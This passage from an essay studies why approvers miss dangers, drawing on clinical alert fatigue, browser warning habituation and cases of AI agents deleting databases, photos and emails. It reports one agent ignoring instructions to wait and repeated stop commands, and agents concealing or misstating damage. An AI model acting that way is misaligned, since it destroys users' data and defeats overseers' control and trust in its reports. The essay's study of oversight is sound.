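Override rates alone can't distinguish this nurse from one who picks alarms at random, because a person can dismiss the right number of alerts and still dismiss some of the wrong ones. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one interaction alert in 11 justified action before the next regular visit. Doctors typically accept 13% of interaction alerts, so they seem to dismiss about the right share. But in the cases that did justify action, the prescribing doctor had not acted. The comparison is a little unfair to doctors, since a drug they had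 stopped in response to an alert would no longer have been on the patient's list.

Ignoring most dose alerts may have been reasonable, but the UCSF order was for 38½ tablets, and hardly any correct order is that large. Wachter compares the order to a road sign with a speed limit of 2,500 miles per hour. The number of tablets was far stronger evidence of danger than the fact that an alert appeared, and anyone who judged this alert by how most alerts turn out ignored that evidence.

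The formula also misses some effects of answering alerts. One study cited in *Improving Patient Safety by Combating Alert Fatigue* (2016) estimated that 331 drug alerts were needed to prevent one adverse drug event. At ten seconds each, that is 55 minutes of work, which seems well worth doing to prevent an injury. But each interruption also breaks a doctor's concentration and makes them less likely to read the next alert. For a hospital deciding which alerts to display, *C* includes how much a useless alert reduces doctors' attention to all the useful ones.

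### Tiers of severity

If people neglect severity, the display can make it more visible. PSNet suggests using different colours and signal words for each level of alert, and letting only the severe ones interrupt. The best-known test is a 2009 comparison by Paterno and colleagues of two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* reports that clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that sorted alerts by severity, compared with 34% at the other.

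This comparison doesn't show that labels alone produced the 66-point difference. The two hospitals may have differed in other ways, and people rarely do anything 100% of the time by choice. A hospital would record 100% if its software prevented anyone from continuing past a severe alert. In that case the result is evidence for blocking the worst orders, but little evidence about whether doctors pay more attention to a red box than a yellow one.

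Better evidence on attention comes from three Swedish emergency departments. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 monitor alarms. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. It took about 128 more alarms an hour to slow the response to a high-severity alarm by one second, but only about five more to slow the response to a low-severity one by the same amount. Confirming an alarm is not the same as treating the patient, but these staff clearly did not apply a single response rate to all alarms.

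A severity label loses its value if the software applies it too freely. At a large teaching hospital, the system generated 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts between 2019 and 2021, and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them (*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*). Combining two kinds of blood thinner triggered 49.8% of the alerts. Taking both at once can cause dangerous bleeding, so deleting the rule would be risky. But the system also checked for interactions over too long a period, which produced false alarms. A shorter period would prevent alerts for patients who had stopped one drug before starting the other, while still flagging those taking both at once.

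Pharmacists at this hospital later reviewed some of the overrides. They recommended a change in 3.2% of those they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of the recommendations, so it took about 40 reviews to produce one change. Doctors probably listened partly because a pharmacist who has looked at the patient's record sends them far fewer false alarms than the software does.

Alerts that take account of the individual patient also do better. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%) about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them process the drugs slowly, according to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. They accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had already taken such a painkiller and 96% when the patient had not. As with cisapride, some of these doctors were probably right to rely on a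 patient's past tolerance, but a painkiller can still cause a bleed after months without harm.

### Removing alerts

Another remedy is to remove alerts that don't matter, so that more of the remaining ones are worth reading. One academic medical centre found that its new system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. It withdrew and redesigned the system, cutting alerts by 75%, and doctors accepted the new version better. The review describing this case does not report whether all the significant alerts survived the cut, but if they did, their share rose from 8% to about a third.

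Progress can be much slower. At a dermatology clinic, three dermatologists graded every medication alert from two months of 2014. *Improving Patient Safety by Combating Alert Fatigue* reports that after ten months of meetings with the hospital's software committees, low-value alerts had fallen 27%, from 572 to 415, while the clinic kept the more valuable ones. The graders disagreed about some alerts, and an alert that is useless to a dermatologist, such as one about long use of steroid creams, may help a family doctor. The clinic did not measure whether doctors read the remaining alerts more carefully or whether fewer patients came to harm.

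Software companies have their own reason to keep useless alerts. PSNet notes that developers fear being held liable if they remove a warning and a patient is then harmed. When a doctor dismisses a warning, the blame for any harm shifts to the doctor, even if the warning was never likely to prevent it.

Wachter proposes removing any alert that people override every time, because an alert that nobody acts on protects nobody. But a high override rate doesn't prove that the danger is imaginary. The doctor and the pharmacist at UCSF both clicked out of a correct overdose alert, and a rule based only on clicks would count both overrides as reasons to delete it. Investigators in a study summarised by PSNet took a safer approach by first reviewing antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts. They found that many overdoses had reached patients and caused symptoms, and only afterwards used the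 data to remove some of the useless alerts.

A hospital that reviews its overrides in this way can also find dangers that need more than an alert. For example, software could block any order for more than ten times a patient's usual dose until a second person checks it against the patient's record. This limit would have stopped the order for 38½ tablets, and it would seldom interrupt anyone because correct orders that large are extremely rare.

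## Web browser security warnings and habituation

Hospital staff learn to ignore alarms partly because few of them matter. But people can also pay less attention to warnings that are always accurate, because they have seen the same screen many times. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) defines this effect, called habituation, as "decreased response to repeated stimulation". Much of the evidence comes from the warnings that browsers and phones display before someone opens a dangerous website or installs a program.

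Vance and colleagues use a theory in which the brain stores a model of a screen when a person first sees it. If a later screen looks similar, the brain responds less and relies on the stored model, so the person can overlook new words in a familiar box. Unlike alarm fatigue, this habituation doesn't require the person to learn that the warnings are unreliable. They distinguish it from habit, which is a learned action such as clicking "Yes" as soon as a box appears. Habituation affects whether the person takes in the box at all.

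Removing false alarms should therefore reduce alarm fatigue, but people may still habituate to the accurate warnings that remain.

### Brain scans and eye tracking

To observe habituation directly, Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each person saw 40 security warnings four times a day and rated how severe each one was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed between showings, with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers had picked these four changes from 12 they had tried earlier.

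Activity in visual areas of the brain fell as the warnings repeated. The average number of points participants looked at per image also fell, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced this number by about 0.31 for a fixed warning and 0.20 for a changing one. Attention recovered only partly overnight.

No real attack or false alarm followed any of these warnings, so participants had no new reason to think them unreliable. New images each day helped the researchers separate the effect of repetition from tiredness. However, someone who has already read a warning 19 times isn't necessarily making a mistake by looking at it less. It becomes a mistake if they miss a change in the text or stop following its advice.

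### Three weeks of app permissions

Vance and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 102 students installed apps on their own Android phones for three weeks. Before each installation, a screen listed the app's permissions. The researchers had told students to refuse any app with permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these rules, and the instructions warned that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

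Some students saw a permission screen that always looked the same, while the others saw 16 designs, half of them animated, with a new set of four every four days.

| Permission screen | Students | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed appearance | 55 | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 47 | 87% | 76% |

Students saw an average of 4.7 permission screens a day, or about 71 in total. An approver who answers 50 prompts a day sees that many prompts before the end of the second day. Breaks helped somewhat. The odds that a student would refuse a risky app roughly doubled after a day or more without these screens, though this estimate is imprecise.

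Vance and colleagues acknowledge that students may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. But this applied equally to both groups, so it can't easily explain why one ended 21 percentage points ahead of the other. That difference is good evidence that a fixed appearance makes people miss more. The remaining fall of 11 points, from 87% to 76%, could come from habituation, from learning that the apps were harmless, or both.

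The analysis covered only risky requests, so it doesn't show whether students whose screens changed also refused more harmless apps. More than a third of the requests were risky. If only one request in 5,000 were dangerous, an approver would face the prevalence effect as well as habituation.

### What people do with real browser warnings

People who are habituated to warnings can still heed some of them. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used anonymised usage data from Chrome and Firefox to measure the click-through rate for more than 25 million warnings, meaning the share that people bypassed to continue to the site.

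| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity (certificate warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two kinds of warning are almost always correct, so their click-through rates are close to the rates at which people ignore real threats. Most people heeded these warnings. A certificate warning can mean that somebody is intercepting the connection, but often the site's owner has only made a mistake, so many of the people who clicked through certificate warnings may have been right to do so.

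The gap between the browsers' click-through rates on certificate warnings also overstates the difference in how people behaved. Firefox normally remembered a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one suspicious site but visits another nine times. That person's click-through rate would be 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

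About 47% of people who bypassed Chrome's certificate warnings decided within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back decided within 3.5 seconds. People bypassed the most common certificate error fastest, and did so 82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of fatigue. It could equally be a sign of familiarity with the site, since someone who visits the same misconfigured site every day has good reason to click through quickly.

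Technical users were not reliably more careful. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, bypassed 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no special protection against phishing. But Linux users bypassed fewer of Chrome's malware warnings than Windows users did (13.9% versus 23.5%). So a company shouldn't assume that programmers will heed warnings better than other people.

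Requiring an extra click seemed to do little to stop users from bypassing warnings. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users bypassed them more often than Firefox users did. Extra information didn't help much either, because hardly anyone opened it. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of certificate warnings. If the decisive fact about an agent's action is behind a link, most approvers will probably never see it.

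Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, using visual cues to steer people towards the safe choice. In a field experiment, the new design raised the share of people who heeded the warning by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released it in Chrome 37, that share rose from 37% to 62%. The redesign changed behaviour on a large scale, but people may not have become better at telling an attack from a harmless error, because a design that steers everyone towards the same choice can raise the share even if nobody reads the warning.

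### Making people look at the key field

An approver needs to notice the one detail that makes a request dangerous. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested ways to draw people's attention to such a detail. Some kept the risky option unavailable until the person had waited or interacted with the detail.

In the first experiment, 2,277 online workers thought they were reviewing games. One game seemed to require a browser plugin from Microsoft, and a box asked whether to install it. For about half the workers, the box named the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft". In a separate experiment, 872 workers answered the same box repeatedly for several minutes, with "Yes" as the only available answer. Then the line showing a running count of their answers changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The researchers recorded how many workers followed the instruction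 the first time it appeared.

| Design of the box | Installed the genuine plugin | Installed the fake plugin | Noticed the change after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63% | 61% | 14% |
| Key field in yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 15% |
| Animated highlight and a delay | 60% | 31% | 59% |
| Swipe the mouse across the key field | 56% | 36% | 58% |
| Retype the key field | 60% | 32% | 74% |

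With the ordinary box, people installed the fake plugin almost as often as the genuine one. Having to retype the name nearly halved installations of the fake plugin but barely affected installations of the genuine one, so people were distinguishing between the two and not just becoming more suspicious. The bright colours helped people seeing the box for the first time, but made almost no difference once people had seen it repeatedly.

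The benefit of forced attention survived repetition, at least for a few minutes. People with these designs typically answered about 22 boxes before the text changed, which is few compared with the thousands an approver answers. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied how often people saw a box. According to Vance and colleagues, more frequent exposure cut the share who immediately noticed a change to about a third. The 2013 results may also overstate the benefit of the forced designs, because annoyed participants had more reason to try the "No" button once it became available.

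Retyping the publisher's name also helps separate failures to notice it from misjudgments of risk. With the ordinary box, 53 of 87 people installed the fake plugin, and 44 of those 53 could not later pick its publisher from a list. Among people who had to retype the name, 31 of 96 installed the plugin, but only eight of those 31 failed to identify the publisher. So retyping removed most of the failures to notice, but 23 people apparently saw the strange name and went ahead. In pilot tests, people like this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. They had misjudged how likely harm was, and looking at the name again would not have corrected that.

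The results were weaker for the box that most resembles an approval prompt. In another experiment, a game asked for permission either to store a cookie, which is harmless, or to access every file on the computer. With the ordinary box, 57% of people allowed the cookie and 51% allowed access to every file. Retyping cut these figures to 23% and 7%, so it also stopped many harmless requests. Doubling a five-second delay to ten seconds reduced harmless and dangerous approvals by similar amounts. Each group that saw a new design had only about 30 to 40 people, so the percentages are rough. Participants could also abandon the game and lose almost nothing, whereas a programmer usually needs the agent to finish the job.

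### Herley's case for ignoring advice

Forced attention takes time on every request, including the thousands that are harmless. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that people are often right to reject security advice for this reason. Everybody pays for the advice in effort every day, but it benefits only those who would otherwise have become victims. If the advice lowers a person's yearly chance of harm by Δ*p*, and a victim suffers harm *H*, following it is worthwhile only when

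yearly cost of the effort < Δ*p* × *H*.

Herley applies the expected-loss rule to precautions, and the main example is checking web addresses to avoid phishing. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year, and Herley supposes that each one spent ten hours sorting out the damage. Averaged over all users, that is 2.2 minutes a year. Checking addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, so even if it prevented every attack, it would take 164 times as much time as it saved.

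Herley also found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm. That finding may understate the warnings' value because it leaves out the attacks they deterred. Herley notes that attackers avoid faulty certificates so as not to trigger the warnings. Deterrence matters less when an agent deletes the wrong database by mistake, because there is no attacker to deter.

The phishing argument depends heavily on the size of the loss. Herley values users' time at $14.50 an hour, so a precaution that takes a minute a day costs each user about $88 a year. If it prevents every attack and 0.37% of people would otherwise become victims each year, it breaks even when each victim would lose about $24,000. If only one person in 10,000 would become a victim, the loss would have to be about $880,000. Herley's suggestion that it may be impossible to design worthwhile advice for really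 rare attacks therefore holds only if the losses are not correspondingly large.

Herley also trusts most people's judgment in ignoring password advice, since they do so without apparent ill effect. Their experience is reasonable evidence when losses are frequent and modest, but poor evidence about a rare catastrophe, because nearly everyone who ignores the danger will be fine until the catastrophe happens.

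Another part of the argument is that banks refunded most stolen money, so customers had little to gain from extra care. An approver may also have little to gain from extra care when a mistake would destroy a customer's records rather than their own. Clicking through can then be rational for the approver even though it is a terrible policy for the company.

Herley's insistence on counting the value of people's attention does carry over to agent approvals. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiment, swiping across the key field still added three to four seconds after practice. At $120 an hour, four seconds of an approver's time cost about 13 cents. Suppose that one request in 5,000 is dangerous and swiping raises the share of dangers caught by ten percentage points. Swiping then prevents an average of $4 in losses per request if a disaster would cost $200,000, but only one cent if it would cost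 $500. Under these assumptions, requiring the swipe makes sense only when the possible loss exceeds about $6,700.

### From warnings to requests for permission

A browser shows a malware warning because it has detected something wrong, so the safe choice is nearly always to turn back. Approval prompts often appear just because the agent wants to run a command, and approving is usually right. The low click-through rates for malware warnings therefore don't give us reason to expect approvers to stop most dangerous commands. Google's method of steering people towards the safe choice would also work badly on ordinary prompts, because it would mainly stop harmless work. It suits actions for which refusal is a sensible default, such as permanently deleting live data.

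Approvers of agent actions should habituate too, since they see the same layout far more often than the students saw their permission screens. Randomly varying every prompt's appearance would probably slow this, but the students still became less careful, and random variation doesn't show the approver which requests are dangerous. A distinct appearance for rare and serious actions would show this, and approvers would see it too seldom to get used to it quickly. But Vance and colleagues note that habituation can spread from one signal to another, so a serious prompt that resembles the routine ones may lose some of its effect before an approver first sees it.

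Forced attention looks like the most promising of these methods for approval prompts, because it helped people notice a changed detail in a dialog box they had seen many times. An approver might have to type the name of the database before allowing a deletion. This only works if the prompt includes the name, which a prompt to run `npm test` doesn't.

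## Data deletions by agents and what their users had approved

Making an approver type a database's name to confirm a deletion can help only if the software pauses for approval. Three people have publicly described agents deleting their data in February 2026. One had turned off approval prompts, one had approved a different deletion, and one had told the agent to wait for permission but never received a request.

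### A course platform's database

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the data engineering school DataTalks.Club, described losing a production database in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), a post on his blog alexeyondata. He added details in a Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?* He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes whatever that file lists.

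On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev was using Claude Code to add a second website to the setup that ran his course platform. The agent had advised keeping the two separate, but he shared the setup to save perhaps $5–10 a month. He was on a new laptop and had left Terraform's state file, which records what already exists, on the old one, so Terraform started building everything again. Grigorev was surprised to see about a hundred new items instead of five or six. The agent was already creating them, because he was running it in a mode that skips approval prompts.

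Grigorev stopped the agent and told it to delete only the new duplicates, and to show him the list first. He doesn't say whether he saw the list. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive containing the old state file and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, so the state file now listed the live course platform, but Grigorev didn't notice. When the agent proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the cleanup, he let the agent run it. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups.

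Grigorev says he saw the command and didn't stop it, though Rootly's summary says he approved it. He had switched off the approval prompts that would have made the agent wait for his answer, so the command would run unless he interrupted it. In effect, he approved it in advance when he switched the prompts off.

An approval prompt that showed only the command might not have saved the database. Grigorev teaches Terraform and knew what `terraform destroy` does, but he was wrong about what the state file contained. Terraform's own check is more useful because, by default, it lists everything `terraform destroy` is about to delete and waits for a "yes". In his timeline, Grigorev blames an "auto-approve" command, which skips that step.

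Grigorev read the dangerous command but didn't notice the danger. When the site went down, he stayed calm at first because he expected to restore the previous night's backup. He didn't know that deleting the database would also delete its backups. He doesn't say whether expecting an easy recovery made him more willing to let the command run. If it did, he also gave too little weight to how severe a failure could be. Amazon, which hosted the database, found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

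Sharing one setup saved $10 a month, or $120 a year. Assuming that losing the platform would have cost $60,000, sharing was worthwhile only if it raised the yearly chance of that loss by less than one in 500. Grigorev has since separated the two projects. He now reviews every Terraform plan, runs destructive commands himself and keeps a backup that Terraform doesn't manage, which limits the loss if he misreads a plan.

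### A folder of photos and an inbox

Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted 15 years of family photos.

Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which the agent explained that, while reorganising the photos, it had run a script that deleted a folder it took to be empty. If that explanation is right, Davidov's permission to delete temporary files was unrelated to the loss of the photos. The published accounts don't establish whether he also saw an approval prompt for the script. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the deletion bypassed the computer's Trash, but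 that he recovered the photos through an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days.

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails without her approval. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes a screenshot of the conversation, in which Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

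Yue blames compaction. When a conversation grows too long for a model, the software replaces older parts with a summary, and her instruction was lost when this happened. An ordinary approval prompt doesn't depend on the model's memory, because the program around the model holds the command back until somebody answers.

Yue's agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and gained her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. But only her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. People in the gambling experiments who keep pressing the risky button will eventually see the rare loss, but Yue could have used the small test inbox for years without seeing this failure.

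| What the agent deleted | What the user saw beforehand | What the user had approved |
|---|---|---|
| Course database | The proposal to run `terraform destroy`, but not the change of state file | All commands in advance, by switching prompts off |
| Family photos | A request to delete temporary files | Deleting the temporary files |
| Emails | No request | Nothing, and she had told the agent to wait |

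In April 2026, an agent working for the start-up PocketOS also deleted a live database without a prompt. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted the database, explains that the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send the deletion command. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports the founder's complaint that Railway's system deleted the backups as well, without asking for confirmation. Railway later recovered the data.

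Grigorev, Davidov and PocketOS all recovered their data with help from an outside company. Grigorev and PocketOS could not restore it from backups on their own, because the command that deleted the data also deleted the backups. An approver who relies on a backup therefore needs to know whether the command can delete it too.

### Prompts that don't show the effect

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compiles 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, about 13 agent tools. Of these reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm.

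Of the 105 reports in which user review contributed to the problem, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that didn't show what the command would do, so six must have involved both. Better prompts might have helped in the 25 reports that involved uninformative prompts but not automatic approval, because someone was still there to read them. But 56 of the 290 reports involved instructions that the model failed to follow, and in 28 of those the instruction had dropped out of the conversation, as Yue's did.

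One report concerned the command `python3 setup.py`, which runs a script with a common name for a file that installs a project. As with `npm test`, the prompt doesn't show the approver the code that will run.

The danger is harder to see in the study's hypothetical example, `cargo build`, which compiles a program written in Rust. Such programs often use other people's packages, and a package can include a script that runs during compilation. A malicious script could copy the programmer's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. The programmer would see only a routine build command and could read all of their own code without finding anything wrong.

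An approval prompt can also obscure an action's effect by showing too much. One user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense script with checks and a search around the edit. It also included an option to stop asking for approval of `sed -i`, a command that changes files directly.

An approver could read a script such as `setup.py` before answering. Suppose that takes five minutes, or $10 of the approver's time, and catches half of the dangerous scripts. If one script in 5,000 is dangerous, reading every script is worthwhile only when the possible loss exceeds $100,000. For smaller losses, it makes more sense to run the command somewhere without access to keys or live data, or to have the software show the command's effects before they become permanent.

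Approvers often can't rely on the agent to tell them that a command did damage. In 68% of the cases where the reports describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it made false statements about what had happened.

### How developers judge risk and recoverability

Developers treat some requests as riskier than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of the people who answered the permission questions said they more carefully check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. For deletion, 69.2% said they were less likely to give permission, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete the computer's C drive, asks the agent to explain deletion requests. If the reason is good, this person prefers to do the deletion personally, much as Grigorev now does.

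Nearly everyone surveyed (98.1%) was more willing to allow read-only access. Reading can't destroy a file, but it can expose a secret, and nobody can undo that. Leaks made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in the 290-report study. Among the developers surveyed, 61.7% said they would never let an agent have sensitive data, but that rule doesn't help when the request looks like a routine command such as `cargo build`.

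Developers also consider whether an action fits the task, and 67.3% said they were less likely to allow one that doesn't. This check is a good way to catch an agent that starts working on unrelated files. It would not have caught `terraform destroy`, because Grigorev had asked for a cleanup and the command looked like a quicker way to do it.

It is hard to judge whether an action can be undone, and people who assume they can always restore their data are sometimes badly wrong. Programmers often rely on Git to undo mistakes, but it can't restore work that nobody has saved to it, and it normally covers only the project's own folder. In the 290-report study, 42% of the incidents and attacks affected something outside the project. Where the outcome was known, 40% caused a permanent loss of at least some data, and only 31% were easy to put right. People may be more likely to report permanent losses,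 so these percentages don't describe agents' mistakes in general.

Some developers judge an agent's work mostly after it has finished. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. Some had set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, but they rarely watched it work. Afterwards they saved time by skimming, by assuming the agent had followed its plan, or by accepting code that passed its tests. These shortcuts may catch faulty code, but a program can pass every test even if the agent has deleted something elsewhere. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, and skipping live monitoring is riskier on long ones.

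The two groups of interviews seem to disagree about unfamiliar work, but both findings can be true of the same person. One of Salerno's interviewees reads requests more carefully when the work is unfamiliar. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know, because they couldn't check it. Careful reading is of limited use to someone who can't recognise a mistake. One developer reviewed every line of a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and thought the lines looked fine.

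### What repeated approvals mean

One of Salerno's interviewees was concerned about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" once the requests started to look alike. Another became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. The first person's safe experience and the second's reading about disasters had opposite effects, which is consistent with the description–experience gap, but two people's recollections are weak evidence. A third approved requests without much thought when in a hurry to finish something.

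Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as evidence of what the user wants. If a tool stops asking about a type of command after ten approvals in a row, a user who never reads the prompts will always reach ten, and a user who reads each one and independently approves 97% will reach ten 74% of the time. Ten straight approvals therefore hardly help to tell these users apart, and the tool would often create a permanent rule from careless approvals. Asking users directly whether they want the rule provides better evidence, though a tired user can also approve that without reading it.

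### Why incident collections can't give a failure rate

It is tempting to estimate the danger of agents from the number of published disasters. If agents take *N* actions, a share *f* of them cause harm, and people publicly report a share *s* of the harmful ones, the expected number of reports is

*R* = *N* × *f* × *s*.

The failure rate is therefore *f* = *R*/(*N* × *s*), but a collection of incidents provides only *R*, the number of reports. If people report one harmful action in 100 (*s* = 0.01), the 158 reports of confirmed harm imply 15,800 harmful actions. That would be about one in 6,300 if agents took 100 million actions over the period, or one in 630,000 if they took 10 billion, and the reports are equally consistent with both rates.

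Some types of failure are also more likely to be reported than others. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that include when they noticed it. The true percentage is probably lower, because people who never discover a leaked password can't report it. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub, a site for sharing code, so programmers' problems are probably overrepresented. News coverage also favours dramatic losses. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records the deletion of Davidov's photos as an allegation, based on one press report, and a lost settings file would be unlikely to get any press coverage. When a person refuses a harmful action, there is usually no damage to report, although AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which a human reviewer refused an agent's harmful code change.

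Comparisons within a collection of reports have the same problem. The 290 reports include 97 about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor, another coding agent, but Claude Code may simply have had more users, or users who reported more. Automatic approval contributed to 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts off. This similarity doesn't show that automatic approval adds little risk, because the figures cover different tools and periods, and agents may take more actions in a session when they don't have to wait for answers.

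Incident reports are more useful for learning which failures are possible. A company could use them to build seeded tests, such as a cleanup command that would reach the live database or the deletion of a supposedly empty folder that contains photos.

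## The study of hidden defects in a coding agent's work

Incident reports leave out mistakes that nobody noticed, but planting mistakes in an agent's work can show how often people overlook them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind with 36 people who could program in Python.

Each participant completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The researchers arranged for the agent's first solution to be correct in two tasks, fail visibly in two, and contain a silent defect in the other two. Code with a silent defect was wrong but passed the checks that participants had to run before submitting it. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

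### A one-character defect

One task called for a function that merges overlapping classes in the same room. If one class runs from 9:00 to 10:30 and another from 10:00 to 11:00, the function should combine them into a single block. A class that ends at 10:00 and one that starts at 10:00 don't overlap, so they should stay separate. The agent's code merged these too, because it compared the times with `<=` (earlier than or equal to) instead of `<` (earlier than).

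The code gives the right answer whenever two classes clearly overlap or have a gap between them. To find the defect, a participant had to try two back-to-back classes or notice one extra character. Only one of the 12 people who received this version fixed it. Nine of 12 fixed a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, perhaps because refunds are obvious to test.

Overall, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues used logs and recordings to work out how far each participant got.

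| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced anything that could have revealed the defect. Most of these people had done some extra checking but didn't know what to check for, so telling them to check would probably have achieved little.

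Some participants left that question to the agent. One asked it to handle unusual cases, and another had it write the tests. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that the same system may both do the work and supply the evidence that the work is sound. An agent that overlooked back-to-back classes when writing the function may overlook them again when writing the tests.

### Confidence, time and thoroughness

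After each task, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they chose 4 or 5 out of 5. Even if everyone who fixed a defect also chose 4 or 5, more than half of the 62 confident ratings would be wrong.

Time spent on a task was a better sign of success. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong, though some of the extra time must have gone on repairing the defect after finding it. Spending longer didn't help much if the defect was hard to think of. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the room-booking task, which almost everyone failed, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, which most passed.

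Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a full point higher out of 5 on the task they got right. A person's sense of having checked more than usual may therefore reflect more thorough checking, although finding a defect also gave people a reason to rate their checking highly. Comparing different people's ratings was less useful, because those who generally rated themselves highly did not spend longer or run more tests than others.

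### The task after a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure made participants more alert when they checked the agent's next piece of work, but that the effect faded quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between.

The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and it is weak. The second figure comes from six people. Each participant had the same order of conditions in both rounds, so the comparison is also between different people, and the six may have been less careful. The tasks differed too, with success rates ranging from 8% to 75%, and the researchers name only two tasks that appeared in both groups. The difference remained when they adjusted for each task's average (*p* = 0.02), but 35 results are too few to support much adjustment.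 The published counts also fall one short of the total of 28 fixed defects. The reported significance test fits 13 of 24 better than 12 of 24, but that change would hardly affect the comparison.

Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, which is a bigger problem for the explanation. If a failure raises scrutiny and the effect then fades, the success rate should return to about 39%, not 9.1%. Most of the gap between 50% and 9.1% therefore comes from the unusually poor results of six people, and the failure itself may have added only about 11 percentage points.

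Simple recency also predicts a fall back to the usual level, because newer outcomes gradually outweigh the failure. In the standard model, a person keeps a running estimate *Q* of how good an option is, and after each new outcome *R* changes it to

(1 − α)*Q* + α*R*.

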